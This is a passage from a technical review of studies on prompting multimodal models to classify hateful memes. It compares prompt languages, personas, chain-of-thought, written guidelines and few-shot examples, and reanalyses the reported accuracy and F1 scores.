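Two members of the same team then tested whether improving the prompt or improving the data helps more. In *Labels or Input?*, Singh, Jaidka and Mukerjee (2025) used a smaller InternVL2 with 4 billion parameters. They asked it whether a meme was hateful, using either a plain prompt with only that question or a category prompt that defined types of hate such as misogyny and xenophobia. The model answered with either true or false, or a number from 0 to 9, where 5 and above counted as hateful. Weighted F1 averages the F1 of the two classes in proportion to their size.

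| Prompt for InternVL2 (4B), without training | Accuracy | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, true or false | 61.6% | 54.5 |
| Category, true or false | 61.8% | 53.1 |
| Plain, 0 to 9 | 63.5% | 60.0 |
| Category, 0 to 9 | 64.5% | 64.7 |

Defining the categories made almost no difference to the true-or-false answers, but it helped when the model had to give a number. In Ouyang and colleagues' experiment, the scale mattered with the plain prompt but hardly at all with the category prompt. The benefit of combining a prompt with an answer format evidently doesn't carry over even between two sizes of the same model.

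Singh and colleagues made harmless counterparts of hateful memes, much as Facebook's annotators had done by hand. They picked memes in which only the caption was hateful, had GPT-4o-mini write a neutral caption, and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce a new meme with a similar background. They wanted to stop models from learning, for example, that any picture of a Muslim signals hate. They then trained several models with and without the 2,479 new memes.

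| Model | Untrained | Trained on original memes | Trained with added neutral memes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 69.8% / 69.1 | 70.8% / 69.6 | 71.9% / 71.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (3B) | 63.5% / 63.8 | 64.2% / 60.1 | 64.8% / 62.0 |
| SmolVLM (2B) | 58.7% / 43.6 | 59.7% / 51.1 | 59.9% / 54.5 |

Each cell gives accuracy followed by weighted F1. The new memes raised accuracy by about a point at most, less than the margin of error of nearly two points that Singh and colleagues report. Some of that gain could also come just from having more data, since the extended training set had about 1,500 more memes.

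The best prompt raised weighted F1 by 10 points and the new memes raised it by two to three, but the two gains aren't fairly comparable. InternVL2 went through only the prompt experiment, and the models in the second table went through only the data experiment. InternVL2 also started from a low score, which left more room for improvement. How much of either gain came from better ranking can't be determined from accuracy and weighted F1. Judging by Ouyang and colleagues' figures for the larger InternVL2, a good part of the prompt's gain may come from a change in the threshold for calling a meme hateful.

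### The language of the prompt

In *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether a prompt should be in the same language as the meme. They used six datasets, each of which they treat as native to its own culture. The datasets contain 3,061 Arabic memes, 6,852 Bengali, 5,029 English (from Hateful Memes), 179 German, 1,000 Italian and 2,263 Spanish (mostly Mexican). Models had to use each dataset's own labels, so for the Spanish memes they could also answer "inappropriate content".

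Wang and colleagues tested seven general-purpose models on each meme with a prompt in English and with one in the meme's own language. They ran each prompt without examples and with one labelled example of each kind, which they call one-shot. For each language, two native speakers agreed on examples typical of its memes. The table shows macro-F1 averaged over the six languages and groups the models by Wang and colleagues' three tiers of sensitivity to the prompt's language.

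| Model | Tier | Zero-shot, English prompt | Zero-shot, native prompt | One-shot, English prompt | One-shot, native prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Robust | 66.7 | 67.1 | 66.6 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | Robust | 52.3 | 49.2 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Moderately sensitive | 62.1 | 55.3 | 65.7 | 65.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Moderately sensitive | 57.4 | 54.9 | 65.1 | 61.3 |
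| InstructBLIP | Highly sensitive | 31.4 | 38.6 | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| CogVLM2-Chinese | Highly sensitive | 48.3 | 28.7 | 43.5 | 52.8 |
| CogVLM2-English | Highly sensitive | 48.1 | 30.2 | 53.4 | 52.4 |

Native-language prompts gave mixed results, although Wang and colleagues conclude that they significantly improve detection. Without examples, they lowered the average score of five of the seven models and raised Gemini's by less than half a point. With examples, they helped four of the seven. Adding examples improved detection more than switching to native prompts did, especially for InstructBLIP.

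The tiers are also less distinct than they sound. Switching to a native prompt moved Qwen's score up or down by an average of about 8 points per language, close to Llama's 9, although Qwen is supposed to be robust. Gemini's score moved by about 4 points. Its average stayed level partly because it gained 7 points on German and lost 8 on Italian. The German result is especially weak evidence because the scores are consistent with a test set of only 19 memes, where a single verdict can change macro-F1 by several points.

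With native prompts, the two CogVLM2 models have identical zero-shot scores on the Arabic, Bengali, German and Italian memes. The Bengali and German scores are almost exactly what a model would get by calling every meme hateful. If that is what happened, either the native prompt pushed the threshold to its extreme or the models failed to understand the question. In both cases, the scores don't measure how well the models could rank the memes.

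GPT-4o-mini's drop comes mostly from Arabic, where its macro-F1 fell from 65.5 to 31.6. In the other languages its score changed by about 5 points or less, and in Italian it rose. When the prompt was in Arabic instead of English, the model wrongly flagged 57% of the harmless Arabic memes, up from 22%, and missed 7% of the hateful ones, down from 14%. The extra flags were hardly better than random. Flagging at random 45% of the Arabic memes that the model cleared with the English prompt would also have raised false alarms to 57%, and would have reduced misses to about 8%.

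These error rates should be read with some caution. They imply a macro-F1 above 40 for the Arabic prompt, not 31.6, so the real drop may be smaller. The "English" and "native" prompts are identical for the English memes, yet the table of error rates lists GPT-4o-mini's false-alarm rate as 45% with one and 29% with the other. The jump in Arabic is about twice that 16-point difference, but smaller differences in the table mean little.

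Wang and colleagues attribute the false alarms to safety training centred on English, which they think made the model react to sensitive words in the language of the native prompt and miss the harmless context. They base this on reading the model's outputs and didn't test it separately. Adding the two examples to the Arabic prompt cut false alarms to 10%, but misses rose to 36%. The examples reversed the shift towards flagging, and may also have helped the model tell hateful content from harmless content.

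Wang and colleagues also tested a common shortcut, translating the caption before asking for a verdict. They put each caption through Google Translate into the other five languages and report that every model did best on the original captions. One Arabic meme shows how this can happen. Its caption is an exaggerated complaint from a lovers' quarrel, roughly "you've put me off girls", but the literal English translation says that someone made the speaker hate girls, which sounds like hostility to women.

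Lost meaning may explain only part of the damage, though. Native speakers rated a sample of the translations for meaning and gave Arabic to English 3.75 out of 4 and German to English 4. The translation also replaced only the caption in the prompt, so the picture still showed the original text. That mismatch could have caused some of the damage, and a system that translated both would avoid it.

### An assigned persona

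A prompt can also tell the model whose judgment to imitate. In *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection*, Civelli, Bernardelle and Demartini (2025) took short descriptions of 200,000 invented people and had IDEFICS-3, an open LMM, answer a political questionnaire as each of them. The answers placed each persona on two axes, economic left to right and authoritarian to libertarian. They chose 60 personas from the four corners of the resulting plane, such as a socialist who opposes free trade and a politician with a conservative agenda. IDEFICS-3 then judged 1,000 memes from each of two datasets as each of these personas.

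The personas' politics made little difference to their verdicts. Cohen's kappa measures agreement, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On Hateful Memes, it averaged 0.863 between personas from the same corner and 0.851 between personas from different corners. In a second experiment, the prompt called 40 personas left-leaning or right-leaning. Kappa was 0.875 between the two groups, 0.879 within the left and 0.906 within the right. The gap was somewhat larger on the other dataset, of annotated tweets with images, where kappa was 0.807 between the groups and about 0.85 within them.

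IDEFICS-3 classified 91.9% of the Hateful Memes items correctly without a persona and 90.8% with one, far above GPT-4o. The most likely reason is that its training data included these memes and their labels. If it had memorized the labels, a persona would hardly change its answers. Civelli and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on test memes whose labels they believed weren't public. Agreement was again almost the same within corners (0.831) and between them (0.828), so memorization can't fully explain why the personas made so little difference.

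*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, used 458 memes that were not in the training data. Without a persona, IDEFICS-3 now scored only 61.6%. The researchers gave 400 personas each to IDEFICS-3 and two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, and this time the personas' politics made a small but consistent difference. Personas with similar politics agreed more with each other, and libertarian-left personas flagged more memes than authoritarian-right ones in all three models.

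For the larger Qwen, with 32 billion parameters, the personas differ almost only in their threshold for flagging a meme. The model flagged 45% of the memes when given a right-wing libertarian persona and 53% when given a left-wing libertarian one. The share of hateful memes it caught rose by 8 points, from 68% to 76%, but so did the share of harmless memes it flagged, from 26% to 34%. Accuracy differed by only one point, so accuracy alone would not show that the left-wing persona flagged about 37 more of the 458 memes.

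Adding a persona to the prompt lowered the macro-F1 of the smaller Qwen, with 7 billion parameters, from 59.4 to 42.3, although Civelli and colleagues say that personas have little or no effect on overall performance. The presence of a persona affected this model far more than the choice of persona. Whatever the persona's politics, the model flagged only 3 to 6% of the memes, although about 45% were hateful.

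## Asking for reasoning before the verdict

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning first, so that its verdict can draw on that reasoning.

There is a plausible argument that reasoning should make models better at judging memes:

1. The meaning of many hateful memes comes from the picture and the caption together.
2. Models can describe a picture and read a caption accurately.
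3. A model that has written down what both contain will work out what they imply together.
4. It will then judge that meaning by the same standard as the people who labelled the meme.

Benign confounders show that the first premise holds for at least some memes. Whether the other three hold depends on the model and on how much help the prompt gives it. A bare request adds only "let's think step by step". A decomposition prompt lists the steps, for example describing the image, then the text, then judging the two together. Guided reasoning adds written rules about what counts as harmful, so the model doesn't have to supply its own standard.

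### "Let's think step by step"

Lin and colleagues tested the bare request on all five GOAT-Bench tasks by inserting the phrase between the meme and the question. Five of the eleven original models improved overall, by an average of 1.4 points of macro-F1, and the other six got worse, by an average of 3.9 points. GPT-4V rose from 70.3 to 71.2, while Qwen-VL fell from 59.0 to 54.0. The five models added later all changed by less than 1.5 points, two improving and three getting worse.

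About half of Qwen-VL's drop in performance comes from sarcasm. When asked to think step by step, it came closer to giving every post the same answer. Its accuracy and macro-F1 imply that it gave its less common answer to only about 99 of the 1,820 posts, compared with about 252 when asked directly.

The same calculation shows how the verdicts changed on the hatefulness task's 750 hateful and 1,250 harmless memes. The counts are approximate and assume that every answer was a clear yes or no. Each cell gives the direct result, then the result with the bare request.

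| Model | Accuracy | Hateful memes flagged | Harmless memes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 71.7% → 71.9% | 595 → 583 | 410 → 395 |
| GPT-4o | 71.7% → 72.0% | 420 → 390 | 235 → 200 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.5% → 72.3% | 471 → 452 | 332 → 256 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 65.2% → 65.8% | 338 → 299 | 284 → 234 |
| Qwen-VL | 64.0% → 63.9% | 223 → 168 | 193 → 141 |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 70.2% → 68.9% | 475 → 523 | 321 → 395 |

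Five of these six models flagged fewer memes when asked to reason, and Qwen2-VL flagged more. For most of them, the change looks like a shift in the threshold for flagging a meme. Qwen-VL, for example, lost 55 correct flags and 52 false alarms, which left its accuracy almost unchanged. Claude is the exception, because it lost 76 false alarms but only 19 correct flags. But with reasoning, its macro-F1 fell on misogyny, offensiveness and sarcasm, and its overall score fell slightly.

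The GOAT-Bench prompt asks for reasoning but doesn't set aside a place for it, so a model could skip it and answer directly. In *ExPO-HM*, Mei and colleagues used a stricter format, with the reasoning in one marked section and the answer in another. They tested this format and direct answers on two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, before any further training. The table gives the macro-F1 scores.

| Model and prompt | Hateful Memes | MAMI | PrideMM |
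|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (3B), direct | 53.1 | 61.1 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (3B), reasoning first | 52.5 | 58.7 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B), direct | 59.8 | 63.4 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B), reasoning first | 65.9 | 63.9 | 59.4 |

The smaller model got worse on all three datasets when asked to reason first. The larger one gained six points on Hateful Memes but lost almost as many on PrideMM, so testing it on either dataset alone would have been misleading.

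### Reasoning in English or Arabic

A model also has to reason in some language, and for a meme in Arabic the choice might matter. Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026), in *AHA-MEMES*, tested this on a new dataset of 5,000 Arabic memes from Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and Twitter. They used nearly the same definition of hate as Facebook, and three native speakers labelled 37% of the memes hateful. The annotators agreed closely, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.91. On the 1,000 test memes, three commercial models gave either a label alone or a label with reasoning in one of the two languages. These are their macro-F1 scores:

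| Model | Label only | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.1 | 70.9 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5 | 62.8 | 64.2 | 64.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 49.9 | 49.3 |

Kmainasi and colleagues point out that the choice of model mattered far more than the prompt. They also suggest that writing in Arabic can introduce errors in less capable models, but this rests on a drop of 0.6 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is too small to show much. The two stronger models each gained less than two points from reasoning in Arabic, which is only slightly better evidence that it helps.

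The gap between two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B was much larger. The "Instruct" version, which answers directly, scored 64.3, and the "Thinking" version, which its developers trained to reason at length, scored 46.9. Their accuracy and recall imply that the Instruct version caught 107 of the 337 hateful test memes and wrongly flagged 27 harmless ones, while the Thinking version caught 26 and wrongly flagged 13. The Thinking version therefore rarely called a meme hateful, and it missed more than nine in ten of the hateful ones. The two versions were trained differently, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

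### MuPHI, a test of combining image and text

When a model misjudges a real meme, it is hard to tell whether it failed to recognise something, such as a politician, or recognised everything but did not understand the meme's meaning. Saha and colleagues built a dataset called MuPHI (Multimodal Pragmatic Harm Interpretation) to separate these two failures. In its harmful memes, the picture and the caption are each harmless alone, and a reader needs little specialised knowledge to see the harm in combining them.

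The team started from 1,400 pairs of image descriptions and captions that other researchers had written to test image generators. The pairs cover hate speech, physical harm, pornography and fraud. A language model removed 111 descriptions that would be hard to draw, such as "a person with dementia". An image generator drew the rest, and the team added the captions afterwards because generated lettering often contained spelling mistakes. Two annotators reviewed every meme and decided whether to keep or revise it. The team also discarded pictures that were too explicit or still poor after another attempt, which left 659 harmful memes.

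For the 971 harmless memes, a large Qwen model suggested positive captions for the same pictures, and annotators chose suitable ones. One picture shows a person eating with chopsticks. The meme counts as hate speech with the caption "strange food tastes", because it presents East Asian food as strange, but is harmless with the caption "lunch break".

MuPHI also includes explanations of why each meme is harmful or harmless. Three models drafted them after being given the correct label, and a fourth merged the drafts. Two people then checked and corrected 330 of the explanations, half of them for harmful memes.

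### Three prompts and seven models

Saha and colleagues compared three prompts on 96 test memes from MuPHI, half of them harmful, and on 500 from Hateful Memes. All three prompts included a transcript of the caption. The direct prompt asked for a verdict and an explanation. The chain-of-thought prompt had separate parts for describing the image and text, interpreting the text in that visual context, and giving the verdict. The decomposition prompt asked the model to describe the image without considering the text, explain the text's meaning on its own, and then judge the two together.

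The table gives macro-F1 for six of the seven models. The averages also include the seventh, another open model.

| Model | MuPHI: direct | MuPHI: chain of thought | MuPHI: decomposition | Hateful Memes: direct | Hateful Memes: chain of thought | Hateful Memes: decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 47.6 | 53.9 | 75.6 | 53.0 | 43.3 | 49.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (7B) | 57.0 | 62.2 | 63.2 | 45.8 | 51.6 | 56.6 |
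| InternVL3 (8B) | 67.3 | 55.9 | 71.1 | 55.2 | 46.1 | 64.7 |
| Qwen3-VL (8B, Thinking) | 48.8 | 48.3 | 75.5 | 52.9 | 42.0 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3-VL (32B) | 45.9 | 52.6 | 67.0 | 63.1 | 40.6 | 52.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.1 | 81.2 | 77.7 | 71.7 | 67.1 | 68.3 |
| Average of six open models | 53.4 | 54.9 | 70.9 | 54.5 | 45.4 | 56.7 |

On MuPHI, decomposition raised the open models' scores by an average of 17.5 points, while chain of thought raised them by only 1.5. On Hateful Memes, chain of thought lowered the scores of six of the seven models, including GPT-5.5. Decomposition raised the open models' average by about two points there, but only three of the six improved and the other three got worse.

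Decomposition added 28 points for Qwen2.5-VL on MuPHI, but on two other harm datasets it added less than a point (HarMeme) and took away 3.6 points (Harm-P). The paper gives results for this comparison only for that model.

With the direct prompt, before decomposition, the open models called most MuPHI memes harmful. They caught between 87.5% and 97.8% of the harmful memes but recognised only 15% to 48% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.5 caught fewer harmful memes, 73%, but recognised 90% of the harmless ones, so its lead came from raising fewer false alarms. Decomposition seems to have helped the open models mainly by making them flag fewer memes.

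The wording of the prompts may explain some of this. The direct and chain-of-thought prompts both asked the model to "explain the exact cross-modal harm mechanism", even when the meme was harmless. The decomposition prompt asked only for the "cross-modal mechanism". A model told to explain the harm in every meme may well see harm in harmless ones. To know how much of the 17.5 points comes from describing the image and text separately, researchers would need to test the decomposition prompt with the same closing request as the other two.

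Decomposition lowered GPT-5.5's score by 3.4 points, or three memes. It corrected two of the model's earlier mistakes and introduced five new ones, all harmful memes that the model now called harmless. A difference this small could easily be chance, but it is consistent with the open models' results, since flagging fewer memes helps a model that flags too many and hurts one that doesn't.

### What the explanations got right

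Saha and colleagues then examined the six open models' explanations. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, compared each explanation with the human-corrected one. It gave separate scores for describing the right visual details, using the right words from the caption, connecting the two, and identifying the same reason why the meme was harmful or harmless. It also judged whether each model's label followed from its explanation.

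The models were better at describing the image and text than at explaining the label. For every model and prompt, at least 87.5% of the explanations scored well on describing the image, and at least 87.5% on describing the text. The share that scored well on connecting the two fell as low as 69.8%. Scores were weakest for the reason behind the label, where 52.1% to 76.0% of explanations did well. In 4% to 29% of cases, the label did not follow from the explanation.

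In one example, a meme shows two $100 bills coming out of a machine, with the caption "look like a million bucks". The model correctly described the machine and the money, and explained that the phrase is an idiom for looking impressive. But it didn't connect the picture to the caption, so it missed the reference to counterfeiting and called the meme harmless.

Saha and colleagues conclude that models perceive the image and text but often fail to combine them into a harmful meaning. The example supports this, but the scores are more ambiguous because half of the test memes are harmless. If a model flags 85% of the harmless memes, as at least one did with the direct prompt, it has to give 41 reasons for harm that the human explanations don't contain. Even if its explanations for the other 55 memes were perfect, only 57% of all its explanations would match the human ones. A score of 52% could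 therefore come largely from inventing harm in harmless memes rather than from misunderstanding harmful ones.

### Changing one half of a meme

The paired memes provide a stricter test by showing whether the verdict changes when the meaning does. Saha and colleagues tested 457 pairs from MuPHI with the same picture but different captions, and 1,050 pairs from Hateful Memes with the same caption but different pictures. In one Hateful Memes pair, the caption about "a truck that comes with a dishwasher" is a joke about appliances with one picture, but refers to a woman as a dishwasher with the other.

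They measured two things. The flip rate is the share of pairs for which the model gives two different verdicts. The correct flip rate is the share for which both verdicts are right. For the chopsticks memes, there are four possible outcomes:

| Verdict on "strange food tastes" | Verdict on "lunch break" | Counts as a flip | Counts as a correct flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmless | Yes | Yes |
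| Harmful | Harmful | No | No |
| Harmless | Harmless | No | No |
| Harmless | Harmful | Yes | No |

A model that understood every pair would score 100% on both measures, while tossing a coin for each meme would give a flip rate of 50% and a correct flip rate of 25%. The results were poor. The flip rate was below 50% in nearly all of the tests, and the highest correct flip rate was 35% on MuPHI and 25% on Hateful Memes.

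They partly reflect the same over-flagging, though. A model that recognises only 15% of the harmless memes in the pairs as harmless can't get more than 15% of the pairs right, even if it labels every harmful meme correctly.

The pairs also give some reason to doubt the high scores with decomposition. When a model gets a pair wrong, it can have at most one of the two verdicts right. A correct flip rate of 35% therefore limits accuracy on the pairs to 67.5% (35% plus half of the remaining 65%). But Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on the 96 test memes was at least 75.6%, because its macro-F1 was 75.6 and macro-F1 can't exceed accuracy on a balanced set. The test memes were probably easier than the pairs. MuPHI has 312 more harmless memes than harmful ones, so some harmless memes may have no harmful counterpart to confuse a model.

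### Guiding the reasoning with written rules

In *Read as You See*, Pan, Quan and colleagues (2025) gave the model rules for judging a meme as well as steps to follow. Their system, U-CoT+, divides the work between a small LMM that processes the meme and a language model that receives only text. They argue that language models reason more reliably than LMMs of a similar size.

The LMM, either LLaVA-1.6 or Qwen2-VL with 7 billion parameters, first answers a general question such as "What is shown in the meme?" and identifies whether the meme shows any people. If it does, the LMM answers further questions about their race, gender, disability and physical appearance, and about whether anyone is a celebrity. These details matter because LMMs often omit them and output only "a person", which can hide who the meme attacks.

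A text-only language model then merges the answers into one description. The same model applies a set of guidelines to this description step by step and gives a verdict, without access to the picture.

People wrote separate guidelines for each dataset after studying its definition of harm, its instructions to annotators and some typical memes. They then tested the guidelines on sample memes. Under the guidelines, the model should look for implied meanings and not assume that a meme is just a joke. The guidelines can also include common patterns, such as stereotypes about women's domestic roles, and exceptions that should count as harmless despite a sensitive subject.

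Pan and colleagues compared the full system with two simpler versions. In one, the LMM looked at the meme and reasoned about it directly. In the other, the language model reasoned about the description without guidelines. The table gives macro-F1 scores. The first column uses Qwen2-VL as the LMM, and the other two use the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as the language model.

| Dataset | LMM reasons about the meme | Language model reasons about a description | Description and guidelines |
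|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 62.7 | 70.0 | 72.4 |
| HarMeme | 60.3 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| Harm-P | 53.1 | 59.9 | 65.4 |
| MultiOFF | 64.6 | 62.9 | 68.4 |
| MAMI | 66.0 | 76.4 | 79.9 |
| PrideMM | 68.4 | 66.5 | 71.4 |

Using a description instead of the picture helped on three datasets and hurt on three. Even where it helped, the comparison isn't quite fair, because the language model was twice the size of the LMM. With a 7-billion-parameter language model, the gain on Hateful Memes shrank from about seven points to four, and the gain on MAMI from ten to under five.

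The guidelines helped on every dataset, but by far the most on HarMeme, where they added 30 points. The accuracy and macro-F1 show that, without guidelines, the model flagged 33 of the 124 harmful memes (27%) and 52 of the 230 harmless ones (23%), so its verdicts barely separated the memes annotators had found harmful from the rest. With guidelines, it flagged 95 harmful memes and 29 harmless ones.

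Correct flags nearly tripled while false alarms fell by almost half, so a new threshold alone can't explain the change. This is the clearest improvement in separating harmful from harmless memes among these prompting experiments.

When Pan and colleagues rephrased, reordered and modified the rules, the average gain on HarMeme was still 22 points of accuracy. The same changes reduced the average gain on MultiOFF from almost five points to half a point, so that result is less dependable. The MAMI gain is also uncertain, because the detailed results list 75.7 and 76.8 for the guided system with the two LMMs, not 79.9. With those scores, the benefit of the guidelines would be less than a point.

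Pan and colleagues tried replacing the human rules with general tips from GPT-4o, which worked less well. The tips raised Qwen's macro-F1 on HarMeme by 14 points but lowered Mistral-12B's by four. The human rules, averaged over the rewordings, raised the two scores by 29 and 15 points respectively. Pan and colleagues found the GPT-4o tips wordy and too general, which fits the idea that a model needs to know how the dataset defines harm.

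U-CoT+ also compares well with GPT-4o-mini, a larger commercial model, when the latter had no guidelines. GPT-4o-mini scored 65.5 on Hateful Memes and 69.5 on HarMeme, 7 and 12.5 points below the guided Qwen. The two tied on Harm-P, and GPT-4o-mini was slightly ahead on PrideMM. The comparison tests the whole system against a short prompt, so it doesn't show that a small model reasons better than a large one, and GPT-4o-mini might have gained just as much from the same guidelines.

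These experiments also don't show how much the reasoning itself contributed, because all three versions in the table reasoned step by step, including the ones without guidelines. The experiments did not test a model that read the same rules and answered immediately. If such a model did equally well, the rules alone would account for the 30-point difference on HarMeme.

### Where the argument for reasoning breaks down

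Models usually extract enough information from a meme to judge it. Pan and colleagues tested this by replacing the small LMMs' descriptions with more accurate ones from GPT-4o-mini. The guided Qwen improved by about half a point on Hateful Memes and one point on HarMeme, but got worse on the other four datasets. Poor vision causes some errors. In one case, the LMM didn't recognise Anne Frank, so the system missed the connection between the ash in the picture and the insensitive caption. But if such errors were the main problem, better descriptions should have helped much more.

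A model may write down the parts of a meme and still combine them incorrectly. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, a meme linked a Middle Eastern man with a plane. Without guidelines, the model interpreted the picture correctly but took the joke to be about a rich man who owned a plane. With guidelines, it identified the allusion to the September 11 attacks. The facts in the description were the same, but the guidelines had prompted the model to look for a worse meaning.

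Mei and colleagues provide broader evidence of this weakness. Besides asking whether a meme was hateful, they asked their two untrained models to identify details such as the type of attack or its target. Nine of the ten scores for these details fell when the models wrote out their reasoning first, which suggests that doing so didn't help them work out how a meme attacks someone. The 7-billion-parameter model's score for naming the type of attack in Hateful Memes dropped from 50.3 to 44.7, even though its yes/no verdicts on the same dataset improved by six points.

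The evidence is strongest against the assumption that the model will judge by the annotators' standard. Kmainasi and colleagues read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in Arabic and found that, in the hateful memes it missed, it had identified the pictures and understood the dialect but dismissed implied attacks on religious groups or women as humour or satire. Its false alarms were mostly rude jokes that the annotators hadn't considered hateful. More detailed reasoning about the picture wouldn't settle either kind of disagreement.

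GPT-5.5 made a similar mistake on MuPHI. With both the direct and the decomposition prompt, it identified that a meme's picture and caption together sexualised their subject. With the decomposition prompt only, it then applied too narrow a definition of harm and called the meme harmless. Even the verdict on the chopsticks meme depends on how hate speech is defined, since a model could correctly interpret "strange food tastes" as mocking East Asian food and still classify the insult as too mild to count.

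Written rules help because they supply that missing standard, which is also why they can fail when a meme falls outside them. Pan and colleagues found this with a PrideMM image that mocked vegans. The annotators had labelled it hateful, but the model judged it harmless because it followed guidelines that were mainly about LGBTQ+ people.

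## Showing the model labelled examples in the prompt

Few-shot prompting, also called in-context learning, shows a model what counts as hateful by putting a few memes with their correct answers in the prompt, followed by the meme it has to judge. A two-example prompt might show one meme with the question "Is this meme hateful?" and the answer "Yes", a second with the same question and the answer "No", and then the new meme with the question left open. The model's weights don't change, so it has to process all the examples again for every new meme.

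Examples could help by making the task clear and by showing what the annotators counted as harmful, for instance whether a rude joke about a politician qualifies. They also suggest a base rate, so a prompt with two hateful memes among four may lead the model to label about half of all memes hateful. And they show what form the answer should take. Any of these effects can raise accuracy. Examples of the annotators' standard could also improve the model's ranking of memes, but a new base rate would only move its threshold, and a clearer format would only reduce unusable answers.

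### From zero to six examples on GOAT-Bench

Lin and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5, the best open model in their first round, between one and six examples. They picked the examples at random and kept them fixed. They repeated the test with Qwen2-VL and a CLIP-based classifier. The table gives the overall macro-F1 on the five tasks.

| Examples | LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | Qwen2-VL (7B) | CLIP-based classifier |
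|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.1 | 63.4 | 51.6 |
| 1 | 55.2 | 55.6 | 46.9 |
| 2 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 52.1 |
| 3 | 48.4 | 54.0 | 54.7 |
| 4 | 52.4 | 53.4 | 55.9 |
| 5 | 52.9 | 53.8 | 56.1 |
| 6 | 40.5 | 54.3 | 56.2 |

Both LMMs got worse with the first example, and adding more never restored their original scores. The CLIP-based classifier improved and overtook both, although it never reached the scores they had without examples. Its gain was uneven, as with six examples it was 17 points better on harmfulness but 17 points worse on misogyny. CLIP doesn't generate text and can't follow a prompt of this kind, so the classifier must have used the examples in some other way, which Lin and colleagues don't describe.

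LLaVA's results on the hatefulness task show what was going wrong. The accuracy and macro-F1 imply the following approximate counts, if every answer was a clear yes or no:

| Examples | Accuracy | Hateful memes flagged (of 750) | Harmless memes flagged (of 1,250) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.2% | 338 | 284 |
| 1 | 62.7% | 368 | 364 |
| 2 | 63.0% | 30 | 20 |
| 3 | 62.8% | 12 | 6 |
| 4 | 63.2% | 119 | 105 |
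| 5 | 63.0% | 230 | 220 |

LLaVA flagged 732 memes when given one example and 18 when given three. Accuracy stayed at about 63% throughout, close to the 62.5% that a model would get by calling every meme harmless. The examples greatly changed how readily the model flagged memes, but this had almost no effect on its accuracy.

Sarcasm accounts for three quarters of the nine points that Qwen2-VL lost overall between zero and six examples. Its macro-F1 on sarcasm fell from 70.2 to 33.6 with a single example, which means it gave the same answer to all but two of the 1,820 posts. With two examples, it gave the same answer every time, and even with six it gave its less common answer to only about 26 posts. On hatefulness, it flagged far fewer memes. With six examples, it caught about 217 hateful memes, down from 475, and its false alarms fell from 321 to 111.

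LLaVA clearly improved only on the misogyny task, where its macro-F1 rose from 48.7 without examples to 69.1 with five. But without examples it had given the same answer to about 905 of the 1,000 memes, so a better threshold alone could have raised its score a lot.

LLaVA's collapse at six examples looks like a different problem. Its accuracy on offensiveness was 39.6%, lower than it would have scored by always giving the same answer, whichever of the two it chose. A likely cause is the length of the prompt. LLaVA-1.5 turns each image into 576 vectors, so the images for six examples and the new meme take up 4,032 of the 4,096 positions its language model can handle, leaving only 64 for the text.

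### Four examples on six datasets

Mei and colleagues compared prompts containing no examples with prompts containing four examples from each dataset's training set. For three of the datasets, they report AUROC calculated from the models' scores. Each cell gives the result without examples, then with four.

| Model and measure | Hateful Memes | HarMeme | MAMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B), AUROC | 63.7 → 63.4 | 71.4 → 73.4 | 67.6 → 68.1 |
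| LLaVA-1.5 (7B), accuracy | 57.6 → 57.2 | 48.6 → 59.6 | 58.3 → 62.7 |
| Qwen2-VL (2B), AUROC | 64.8 → 61.7 | 61.1 → 62.1 | 67.2 → 64.8 |
| Qwen2-VL (2B), accuracy | 54.2 → 59.1 | 56.7 → 65.8 | 51.0 → 58.8 |
| Qwen2-VL (7B), AUROC | 71.9 → 71.5 | 64.8 → 71.5 | 76.2 → 73.4 |
| Qwen2-VL (7B), accuracy | 63.2 → 63.8 | 64.1 → 67.2 | 58.5 → 66.1 |

Over these nine comparisons, accuracy rose by an average of 5.3 points and AUROC by 0.1. The examples made the verdicts more accurate but, on average, barely improved how well the models ranked hateful items above non-hateful ones.

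The larger Qwen2-VL on MAMI is a good case to work through. Its accuracy rose by 7.6 points while its AUROC fell by 2.8. How much accuracy could it have gained from a better threshold alone? Let J be the largest gap, at any threshold, between the share of misogynous memes flagged and the share of harmless memes flagged. The ROC curve then never rises more than J above the diagonal, which limits the area under it:

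AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − J)² / 2

Without examples, the AUROC was 0.762, so J must be at least 0.31. On a balanced test set like MAMI's, accuracy at the best threshold is (1 + J) / 2, or at least 65.5%. Moving the threshold on the original prompt would therefore have produced at least 7.0 of the 7.6 points, and probably more. If the scores of the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold gives about 69% accuracy, which is higher than the accuracy with examples.

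For the other three datasets, Mei and colleagues report accuracy and the F1 of the positive class.

| Model and measure | Harm-P | MultiOFF | PrideMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B), accuracy | 61.6 → 53.5 | 59.6 → 38.9 | 63.4 → 62.1 |
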